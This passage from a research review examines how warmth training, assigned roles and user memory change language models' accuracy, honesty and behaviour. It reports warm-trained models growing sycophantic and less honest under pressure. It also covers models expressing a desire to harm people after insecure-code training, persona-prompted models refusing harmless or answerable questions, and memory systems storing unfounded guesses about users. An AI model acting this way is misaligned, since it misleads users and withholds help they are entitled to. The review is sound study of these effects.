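Refusals could have distorted the comparison, because the team left them out of the scores for every set except disinformation. The original Llama 70B refused 4.5% of the medical questions and the warm version 0.4%, so the warm version may have answered some hard questions that the original refused. But Qwen and Mistral-Small rarely refused before the warmth training, and they lost the most accuracy after it.

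The most informative check was to train models in the opposite direction. The team had GPT-4o strip the warmth back out of the rewritten answers, leaving them direct, concise and emotionally neutral. They trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on these cold answers. They also tried a system prompt that asked the original models to be warm. The 2025 version gives detailed results for two of the models:

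| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Warm training | Cold training | Warm system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, plain question | −9.7 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen 32B, sad user | −20.8 | −0.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 32B, mistaken user | −13.2 | +0.1 | −9.3 |
| Llama 70B, plain question | −4.8 | +7.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama 70B, sad user | −11.5 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama 70B, mistaken user | −4.5 | +5.9 | +0.5 |

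Cold training left Qwen almost unchanged and made Llama 70B more accurate. The cold version of GPT-4o also stayed close to the original, but that comparison is weaker because GPT-4o became unstable during cold training, so the team used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) less than half as large as for the warm version. They made no cold version of Mistral-Small, the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions after warm training.

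The cold models also provide some evidence about a second personality that some users would choose, a direct and unemotional assistant. These models lost little or no accuracy on these tests.

### The distribution-shift reply

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study lacked an essential control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Researchers need this comparison to isolate the effect of warmth. If the control model also gets worse, the conversations are at least partly responsible.

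Their explanation is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the examples a model trains on and the tasks it later faces. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training answers more likely, but does nothing to protect abilities those answers don't require. A model fine-tuned on long chats about poems and computer code might therefore get worse at medical exam questions, even if no chat contains a medical error. ShareGPT consists largely of long conversations, whereas most of the tests use single factual questions. The quality of the answers may also matter, since they came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier and a newer model can learn bad habits by imitating them.

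To test this, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT material as a larger set of 15,870 conversations, in three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original answers, and the second used uniformly warm rewrites. In the third, called adaptive, the tone depended on the request: direct for facts, maths and code, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3 8B.

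The models trained on the original answers got worse. Llama lost 14 points on GSM8K and 9 on TruthfulQA, while DeepSeek lost 27 on GSM8K and 14 on TriviaQA. Averaged over the three models and the three factual tests that both teams used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), the loss was about 6 points whether the tone was original, warm or adaptive. This suggests that training on the conversations caused most of the loss, whatever their tone.

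### Matching the data and the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests much more closely. It included maths, logic and medical questions, requests that invite sycophancy or unsafe advice, and 800 mental-health questions. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one uniformly warm and one with an adaptive tone.

When the training answers were uniformly warm, the average loss of factual accuracy on the same three tests fell from about 6 points to less than 1. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because many of the examples came from the training portions of the tests. It can't explain all of it, because none came from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA and those scores held up too. The training run was also less than a third as long as the one on ShareGPT, so the weights had less time to drift. The experiment shows that a developer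 can make a model warmer with little loss of factual accuracy, but not how much of the benefit came from better-matched data and how much from less training.

Honesty did not hold up as well. The MASK test first finds out what a model says about a question when nothing pushes it either way, then applies pressure to say something else, and checks whether the model contradicts itself. (The 125 disinformation questions in the first study come from the same source, though that team scored only whether each answer was right.) The table shows the honesty scores, out of 100:

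| Training | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| ShareGPT, original tone | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| ShareGPT, warm | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Task-matched, warm | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Task-matched, adaptive | 42 | 51 | 62 |

With task-matched data, uniformly warm training lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The adaptive tone did better than the warm tone in every comparison, on both datasets. Because the warm and adaptive models trained on the same questions, it is hard to argue that warmth played no part.

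The honesty scores need some caution. With only 125 questions, chance alone could produce a 9-point drop, although a 23-point drop is almost certainly real. The scores also vary widely for reasons unrelated to warmth. Qwen's score doubled after training on untouched ShareGPT answers, and all three models scored higher on honesty after training on the warm version of ShareGPT than on the untouched one. The task-matched data had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the data. The warm and adaptive answers may also differ in more than tone. GPT-4o wrote them from scratch instead of rewording a fixed answer, so when a training question contained a user's mistake, the warm reply may have challenged the mistake less.

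The adaptive tone also lowered scores on the three factual tests by about 2 points, slightly more than the warm tone did, and it lowered Llama's score for writing code by 11 points. It made the models less reliably empathetic too. When Shi and colleagues compared the original, warm and adaptive models on six automatic measures of empathy, the warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The adaptive models also learned their tone from the source of each example, so all medical questions, for instance, got the professional tone. But a real question often needs more than one tone, as when an anxious parent wants both reassurance and a list of warning signs.

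### Which explanation fits better

The reply establishes one important point, that a drop in accuracy after warmth training does not prove that warmth caused it. In models of around 8 billion weights, the training data alone can lower accuracy as much. Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the unmodified conversations, so they can't say how much that would have lowered their own models' accuracy.

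But distribution shift does not easily explain the cold models' results. These models trained on the same conversations as the warm models, and Qwen 32B and Llama 70B also used the same training settings for both versions. If the conversations were the problem, the cold models should have deteriorated too, but Qwen lost 1 point on plain questions after cold training and nearly 10 after warm training. Shi and colleagues had no cold version for comparison.

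The distribution-shift account could be adjusted to fit. Short, direct answers look more like exam answers than chatty ones do, so cold rewriting may have reduced the mismatch and offset the damage from training on conversations. That might also explain why Llama 70B improved. But then warm wording is itself part of the shift, because making a model talk like a close friend moves it away from the kind of text in which it answers most accurately, and this is close to saying that warmth reduces accuracy.

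The effects of system prompts are even harder to attribute to forgetting, because prompts leave the weights unchanged. Qwen 32B still did 4 points worse on plain questions with a warm prompt, and 9 points worse when the user was mistaken. Shi and colleagues found similar losses with almost the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA, although that test was scored by exact match, which may have penalised harmless rewording. Llama 8B fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. However, Llama 70B did slightly better on plain questions with a warm prompt, and Llama 8B's maths score rose sharply.

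The two teams may also have observed different kinds of damage. Based on the published settings, the ShareGPT training in the second study updated the weights roughly 500 times, compared with about 200 in the first study, and used twice the learning rate. Heavier training should cause more forgetting, and the results are consistent with that. Training on the untouched answers cut maths scores sharply in two of the three models, while the first study's warm models kept theirs. Forgetting should hurt many skills at once, so a loss that spares maths and broad knowledge but grows when the user is mistaken looks more like a change in how the model responds to the user.

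The studies also used different tests. In the first, the models wrote free-form answers, which let a model dodge the question, soften its answer or agree with the user. The second used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the first team's warm models had also done well on multiple-choice questions. To test sycophancy, Shi and colleagues asked about opinions in politics, philosophy and language research. Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time before the warmth training, so the test could hardly have detected an increase.

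Their results on emotion count against part of the first study. They placed a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions and tested Llama, DeepSeek and their task-matched warm versions. The emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's TriviaQA score by 5 points, but they also lowered the original Llama's by 4, and the warm DeepSeek lost less than its original. If warmth makes a model's accuracy fall more with emotional users, task-matched data may prevent it. The test combined four emotions and did not add false beliefs, so it doesn't cover the case in which the first team found the largest losses.

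Shi and colleagues also challenge the software that the first team used to score warmth. When human raters judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the software picked the same answer only 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This only partly weakens the first team's findings, because their human raters confirmed that the retrained models were warmer, and an answer can be warm without being especially empathetic.

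The evidence suggests that uniform warmth caused most of the loss in Qwen 32B and Llama 70B. The training data could explain much of the loss in the smallest model, and the cause in Mistral-Small is still unclear. The evidence also suggests that developers can avoid most of the factual loss with better data, but that the loss of honesty under pressure is harder to remove. A useful next experiment would be to train copies of a larger model on warm, cold and untouched versions of the same answers, then test all three copies in free text with sad and mistaken users.

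These experiments don't show how a current commercial assistant would behave, because the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026 and companies use more elaborate training than either team did. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that many developers of companion apps probably use simple fine-tuning like theirs.

Reinforcement learning is closer to how large companies train their models, and a small trial of it gave a similar result. Shi and colleagues used it to train Qwen 2.5 7B to write answers that another model rated as empathetic. The trained model's score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, and its maths score did not change. Its scores on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and MASK, which tests honesty, each fell by about 6 points. The trial was a single run with no control for the effects of the training itself.

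### Why traits might travel together

GPT-4o rewrote the training answers under instructions not to add errors. If it followed them, the warm models picked up a habit that the examples did not directly teach. The persona selection model could explain this. It treats the assistant as one of many characters that a language model can write. Marks and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would have given that answer. On this view, training makes the assistant more like that character, including in ways the example did not show.

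The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour more broadly. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Models trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. The broader change from insecure code disappeared when the training requests explicitly asked for such code, even though the code was the same. Adding insecure code unasked suggests a malicious programmer rather than one who is following instructions.

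By this reasoning, training on thousands of reassuring answers in the voice of a close friend would make the assistant more like a close friend, and friends often let mistakes pass. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, and that the people who rate answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. Both explanations imply that the conflict is avoidable. If the training examples showed a warm character who disagrees when necessary, as a good therapist does, the model might learn to be both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues propose this but did not test it. The nearest test is the adaptive tone, whose firm examples are about correcting users. It reduced the share of opinion questions on which Llama sided with the user, but only from 96% to 90%.

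The persona selection model can fit many results after the fact, so evidence from inside the models is valuable. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for a *direction*, a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and others in 2025 that found directions for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. Pushing a model's activity along one of them strengthens the trait, and training data and system prompts can both shift a model along it. That would explain why warm training and warm prompts sometimes have similar effects. Ibrahim and colleagues examined only their models' answers, so their study doesn't show whether warmth training moves a model along its sycophancy direction.

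Personas also seem to share some of this internal machinery. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks. They found a direction in the models' activations that predicted which task the default assistant would prefer. In Gemma, adding this direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other moved the chance of the model choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. The same direction predicted the choices of other personas, though less well. For an "evil" persona, whose preferences were weakly negatively correlated with the assistant's, the correlation between predicted and actual preferences was 0.24.

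The researchers fitted the direction only to choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. So these models do not represent what a persona favours entirely separately from what is true. Changing a persona's preferences could conceivably affect how it handles facts, but the experiment did not test this.

Other evidence suggests that some traits are easier to change separately than others. Ye and colleagues, who isolated personalities by switching off weights, found that the networks for introverts and extroverts differed almost twice as much as those for the "intuitive" and "sensing" types of the Myers-Briggs test, though every difference was small, at around 1% of the weights. When they switched one early block of weights back on in a Llama 3 8B model that they had turned into an INFP, all four of the traits that define the type weakened. The score for "feeling",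 for example, fell from 17 out of 20 to 11. A developer who adjusts those weights to change one trait is likely to change the others too.

Isolating a personality in this way had only a small effect on general ability. Scores fell by up to 1.6 points on MMLU and up to 2.2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Both are multiple-choice tests, and the warm models had also done well on tests of this kind.

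## Experiments that assign a role in the prompt

A company can also change an assistant's persona by adding a sentence such as "You are a world-class expert in physics" to the prompt. A prompt can't make a model forget anything, so experiments with prompted roles avoid the main difficulty in interpreting the warmth experiments. Researchers have tried dozens of roles, mostly occupations or levels of expertise. The warm prompts covered earlier are closer to the cheerful and blunt personalities that companies offer.

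### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all recommended assigning a role in their developer guides. The idea is that text by experts tends to be correct, so a model writing as an expert should be correct more often. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested this on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

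The researchers compared twelve prompts. One assigned no role, and eight assigned the role of a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three assigned the roles of a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The first question set was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhD-level training in the field score about 65% on it. The second was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options for each question. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers asked each model every question 25 times per prompt.

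On GPQA, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On physics questions, a physics expert did not beat the plain prompt, and neither did a mathematics or economics expert. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained, for example, 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain.

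The three roles with little knowledge did more harm. On GPQA, all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role lowered GPT-4o's. But the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. That may be luck, since testing 11 roles on six models gave 66 comparisons, and at least one result this strong would arise by chance around one time in four. Overall, assigning a role can make a model perform below its ability, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

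When the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in a field unrelated to the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Routing questions to the wrong persona may therefore leave them unanswered. For example, a user who picks a legal persona for one task and later asks it about chemistry may get no answer from a model that could have given one.

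Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Personas* that task-irrelevant details in a role description could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest models. A company that lets users write their own personas has little control over such details.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what people use an assistant for. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six small models on a wider range of tasks, using eight expert roles and four behavioural ones, such as a critic and a safety monitor. The prompt for each role came in three lengths.

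Open-ended tasks were scored with MT-Bench, in which another model marks answers out of 10. Giving the model a matching expert role raised scores in five of the eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40), science and engineering (0.60), and extracting information from a text (0.65). Scores fell for coding (0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). In one case, Mistral 7B without an expert role correctly gave 35/36 as the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. When assigned the role of a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 to get nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

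On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest role description and 66.3% with the longest. But longer descriptions improved safety. A detailed safety-monitor role raised the model's refusal rate on disguised harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest version.

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to when a model learns each skill. It learns facts in pre-training, and format, tone and refusal in post-training. They suggest that a role strengthens the skills learned in post-training and may interfere with factual knowledge. This fits the MMLU and safety results, but the MT-Bench evidence is weak. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the coding score was 7.40 ± 0.58 without a role and 6.75 ± 1.0 with one, so the ranges overlap.

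Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3% on MMLU with matched expert roles, and from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions. Guessing would score 25% on a test with four options, so many answers probably failed for a reason other than lost knowledge, such as being in a form the marking software couldn't read. The two models trained mainly to imitate a stronger model's reasoning improved on reasoning, coding and science with any role, relevant or not, which suggests that the extra text helped them more than the expertise did.

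*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a larger test of open-ended answers, also found a trade-off. It compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions, with 38 expert roles across six domains. The overall differences were small. Expert roles made answers more structured and more professional in tone, but less direct and harder to read. They did best in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. In the cold example, a nurse might welcome this style, but the anxious parent would have to search the answer for the warning signs.

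### Using a persona only where it helps

If a role helps with some questions and hurts on others, a system could switch it on only when it helps. Hu and colleagues built one, called PRISM, which a model trains using only its own output and a list of subjects:

1. For each of the 12 roles, the model writes questions that the role ought to be good at.
2. It answers every question twice, once in the role and once without it.
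3. It then judges the two answers side by side, twice, with their order reversed the second time. The role wins only if its answer comes out ahead both times.
4. The developer trains a gate, a small classifier that predicts from a question whether the role would win.
5. The developer trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the role description in the prompt.

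The gate reads the model's internal activity after its first layer, a list of numbers h(x) for the question x. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

R(x) = σ(W · h(x))

If R(x) is at least 0.5, the adapter is switched on. Otherwise the original model answers. The table compares PRISM with no role and with a prompt that assigns the matching expert:

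| Model and measure | No role | Matched expert prompt | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful requests refused | 60.3% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Mistral 7B, harmful requests refused | 85.5% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
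| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests refused | 52.9% | 62.0% | 52.9% |

PRISM preserved the models' knowledge largely by leaving its adapter off. In Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. In the two reasoning models, the gate left the adapter off at least 97% of the time. It also missed some benefits, including all of the safety gain in Llama.

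The third step is a weak point because the model's preferred answer may not be the more accurate one. A polished answer with a false claim could win both comparisons. PRISM shows that a persona's damage to accuracy is avoidable in small models, but it routes by question and ignores who is asking. The nurse and the parent would get the same treatment if they typed the same words. That makes PRISM a general-purpose assistant that changes its manner to suit the task.

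### Results on models from 2026

Most of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026). They took real conversations in which users had asked a chatbot to act as, say, a cardiologist or a data scientist, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns.

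Software checked the constraints, and a large Qwen model scored other qualities from 1 to 5 using a checklist for each task. The table shows five of the eight models:

| Model | All constraints met, without role | With role | Expert depth, without role | With role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 58% | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 58% | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 60% | 3.28 | 3.80 |
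| Qwen3.5 397B | 85% | 56% | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 59% | 1.99 | 2.04 |

Assigning a role made every model worse at following exact instructions, by 17 to 30 percentage points. The decline was larger for limits on an answer's content than for rules about its format. Answers were often longer with a role, but adjusting for length barely changed the result, and the cause is unclear.

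Assigning a role also added depth to some models' answers. One user wanted code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the answer described a generic prediction method. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, the answer dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant gain, so a developer can't assume that a role will deepen a particular model's answers. Users had also chosen these roles for their own tasks, which should make the roles more likely to help.

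The effect on accuracy is still unknown for these models. Ji and colleagues scored the correctness of the answers, but whether roles helped or hurt depended on which company's model did the scoring. They also counted specific claims that the conversation didn't support, such as statistics or named institutions. Roles increased these slightly in most models, but the increase disappeared after adjusting for length. They didn't check whether the claims were false. Repeating the Wharton tests on current models would be more informative than having a model score answers again.

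### How long a persona lasts

An assistant can also lose an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron.

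Each character took part in two kinds of conversation, both more than 100 rounds long. One was made up of interview questions, such as one about a favourite book. The other was made up of practical requests from real users, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the start to the end, and asked the same test questions at each point.

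The personas faded gradually. The models' style, knowledge of the character and consistency in staying in character all declined, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a role. By the end, software that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between answers with and without a role. The personas faded faster with practical requests. They faded more slowly in larger models, but the fading was still significant in all of them, and the conversations were well within the length the models could handle.

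This fits the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that models drifted from the default Assistant in emotional conversations but stayed near it in practical ones. In both studies, the subject of the conversation shifts the model towards the kind of character that usually talks about it.

A persona makes some of a model's responses worse while it lasts. At most points in the conversation, the models followed exact instructions less accurately in a role than without one, which supports the finding on newer models. They were also more likely at first to comply with harmful requests, and more likely to refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to give out Minnie Mouse's home address when playing the teenager Juno MacGuff. In the interview conversations, the quality of answers to ordinary requests rose towards the normal level as the character faded. In the conversations with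 practical requests, it rose and then fell, but it also fell for models without a role, so the late decline came from the length of the conversation.

This is a problem for companies that sell personas, because a user who chose a tutor that asks questions may end up with one that gives answers, perhaps without noticing. Measures that keep the persona in place, such as repeating its description, might also preserve its drawbacks. But playing a fictional character is more demanding than changing tone, and conversations of 100 rounds are extremely rare, so users of a cheerful or blunt assistant may see much less of either problem.

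### Confidence and correctness under a role

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its correctness. It is poor when confidence is too high or too low overall, or when confidence doesn't reliably differ between right and wrong answers. There are few direct measurements of calibration under a persona, and all of them use models from 2025 or earlier.

The clearest evidence on the overall level comes from Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They told GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to act as an expert in a subject, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models answered science questions in groups of ten, from high-school to graduate level. In a separate prompt, they estimated how many of the ten they would get right. To measure the effect of a role, the researchers compared overconfidence with and without it:

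shift = (confidence in role − accuracy in role) − (confidence without role − accuracy without role)

In all three models, stated confidence clearly rose in expert roles and fell in layperson roles, while accuracy stayed about the same. Demographic roles had a similar effect in Claude and Llama, which were underconfident in every demographic role and stated lower confidence as women than as men. GPT-4o's confidence varied less across these roles.

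Whether such a shift improves calibration depends on the questions. Suppose a model gets 40% of some hard questions right but its stated confidence is 60%, so it is overconfident by 20 points. An expert role that adds 15 points to its confidence would widen the gap to 35 points, and a layperson role that subtracts 15 would narrow it to 5. Now suppose the model gets 95% of some easy questions right and its stated confidence is 85%. The expert role would raise its confidence to 100%, which is 5 points too high, and the layperson role would lower it to 70%, which is 25 points too low. Each role looks well calibrated on one set of questions only because its shift happens to roughly offset the model's original error there.

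Assigned personality traits also affect a model's confidence. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge how relevant documents were to a search query and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each prompt assigned a persona that was high or low in one of five personality traits. Highly conscientious personas were confident whether they were right or wrong, while highly neurotic ones were less confident in both cases. Personas low in conscientiousness struck the best balance between high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and personas low in agreeableness generally agreed best with human judges. Because these are judgements of relevance, the same traits might have different effects on factual questions.

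There is less evidence on telling right answers from wrong ones, and it is less direct. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 31 personas, from a literary critic to a taxi driver, and asked which of two stories was more like a third. The personas tended to disagree on harder questions and agree on clearer ones. A majority vote across all personas and models was right 76% of the time, compared with 64% to 68% for individual personas. A company might therefore treat agreement between personas as a rough sign of how reliable an answer is.

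A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy even when the prompt assigns no role. Xu and colleagues found that models gave similar confidence to easy and hard questions when they answered and rated their confidence in the same response. On graduate-level chemistry, GPT-4o got 35% right, with a calibration error of 48.5 percentage points. Asking for the confidence estimate separately cut the error to 16.1 points and hardly changed accuracy. That improvement is larger and more dependable than the one from choosing a modest persona.

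Even the ordinary role of assistant seems to raise a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as the assistant's own than when a user supplied it. The extra confidence did not make them better calibrated. Sycophancy would instead predict more confidence in the user's answers.

The studies of confidence under a role asked models to state their confidence as a number, but users mostly judge confidence from wording. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* found that expert roles make an answer seem more expert, and the Wharton tests suggest that these roles rarely make it more accurate. Users could easily trust such an answer too much, even if the model never states a number.

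### Predicting how a persona will behave

Researchers also use "calibration" to mean a user's ability to predict a persona's behaviour, which is separate from the model's own calibration. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people read a chatbot's system prompt, predicted six traits such as empathy and sycophancy, chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes and then rated the same traits. Each participant used two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a helpful assistant and a bold character willing to play any role.

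The researchers compared people's ratings with scores calculated from the model's internal activity. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character. Chatting didn't reduce the errors, which were 0.64 and 0.69 afterwards. Showing people the internal scores during the chat reduced their errors modestly, and most for the role-playing character.

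These are errors only if the internal scores are accurate. One participant gave a chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy after reading a series of supportive replies, although its internal score was negative throughout. The participant may have misjudged the model, or the score may not have reflected what the replies were like to read. The difference between the two personas was only about 0.06, which is small compared with people's errors in predicting either one.

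## Experiments that give the model a user's profile and history

In the training and prompting experiments, researchers chose a persona for the model. A product with memory can behave like a different assistant for each user without anyone designing a persona. The company writes one system prompt for everybody, but the model also receives notes about each user, and those notes can change its tone, its advice and sometimes the facts it gives.

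Researchers measure the effect of a user's profile or past conversations by asking a model the same question with and without them. Any consistent difference in the answers comes from the added text. Most of these experiments use invented users, and many use questions chosen to expose problems, so they are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does.

### How a product adds the user to the prompt

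ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. The first is saved memories, which are short notes, for example that the user is travelling to Singapore in July. According to a 2025 blog post, Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, these are in a section of the system prompt, each with a timestamp. The second kind draws on past conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a process it calls "dreaming", in which ChatGPT goes through the chat history in the background and selects what to keep. According to OpenAI's help pages, relevant information from past conversations may then appear in new ones, and it can change over time. Willison (2025), a software developer, concluded that ChatGPT would now be continuously customised to each user.

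A full history is usually too long to include, so software has to pick from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a typical system for their experiments:

1. A router decides whether the question calls for memory at all.
2. If it does, the software turns the question and each past conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its subject.
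3. It selects the three conversations whose numbers are most similar to the question's.
4. It gives the model those conversations, a description of the user and the question.

This kind of search finds conversations about the same subject, which aren't always the ones that help. If the user who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds has told the assistant so several times, the search will probably retrieve those conversations when that user next asks about antibiotics.

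Users don't write most of this material themselves. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite that audit in *DRIFTLENS* and note that memory systems store entries without any explicit action by the user, and that the entries often record psychological traits.

The notes can also be wrong. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the resulting claims about the person had no adequate support in the three facts. The share was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative. Tasks like describing the apartment require guessing, so these rates are higher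 than an ordinary question would produce. The greater danger is that a product stores the guesses. In a pilot with two users, most models added roughly 5 to 15 new guesses to their notes in each round of conversation. The five models that added guesses fastest almost never removed any, but their instructions did tell them to preserve earlier entries.

### Questions that need the user

An assistant that knows nothing about the user can't answer some questions well. For example, common decongestants can raise blood pressure, so a user with high blood pressure who asks what to take for a blocked nose needs different advice from most people. The facts are the same for everyone, but the profile includes a detail the user didn't think to mention. An assistant without memory could ask about blood pressure, which takes an extra turn, or add a warning, which makes the answer longer for everyone.

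Memory matters most when the question is about the user's own past. Deng asked a small model about facts that fictional users had stated in earlier conversations. It answered 3.3% of the questions correctly with no history and 35.3% when software retrieved passages from the history. With an adapter trained on each user's history, it answered 73.7% correctly, but the adapter also tended to invent answers when the history didn't contain them.

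Long histories are harder to use. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on questions about users with around 100 past sessions each. The models answered between 24% and 50% correctly, depending on how the system selected or summarised the history. A model without memory could answer these questions only by luck, so even a poor memory system helps a lot.

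For everyday requests, the benefit is less clear. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine of the person's memories and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories:

| Instructions and model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | No preference |
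|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

Memory made answers more popular for two of the models and much less popular for the third. People tended to prefer the answer with memory when the memories were relevant and its assumptions about the user were justified. They also favoured longer answers with more headings, a preference unrelated to memory.

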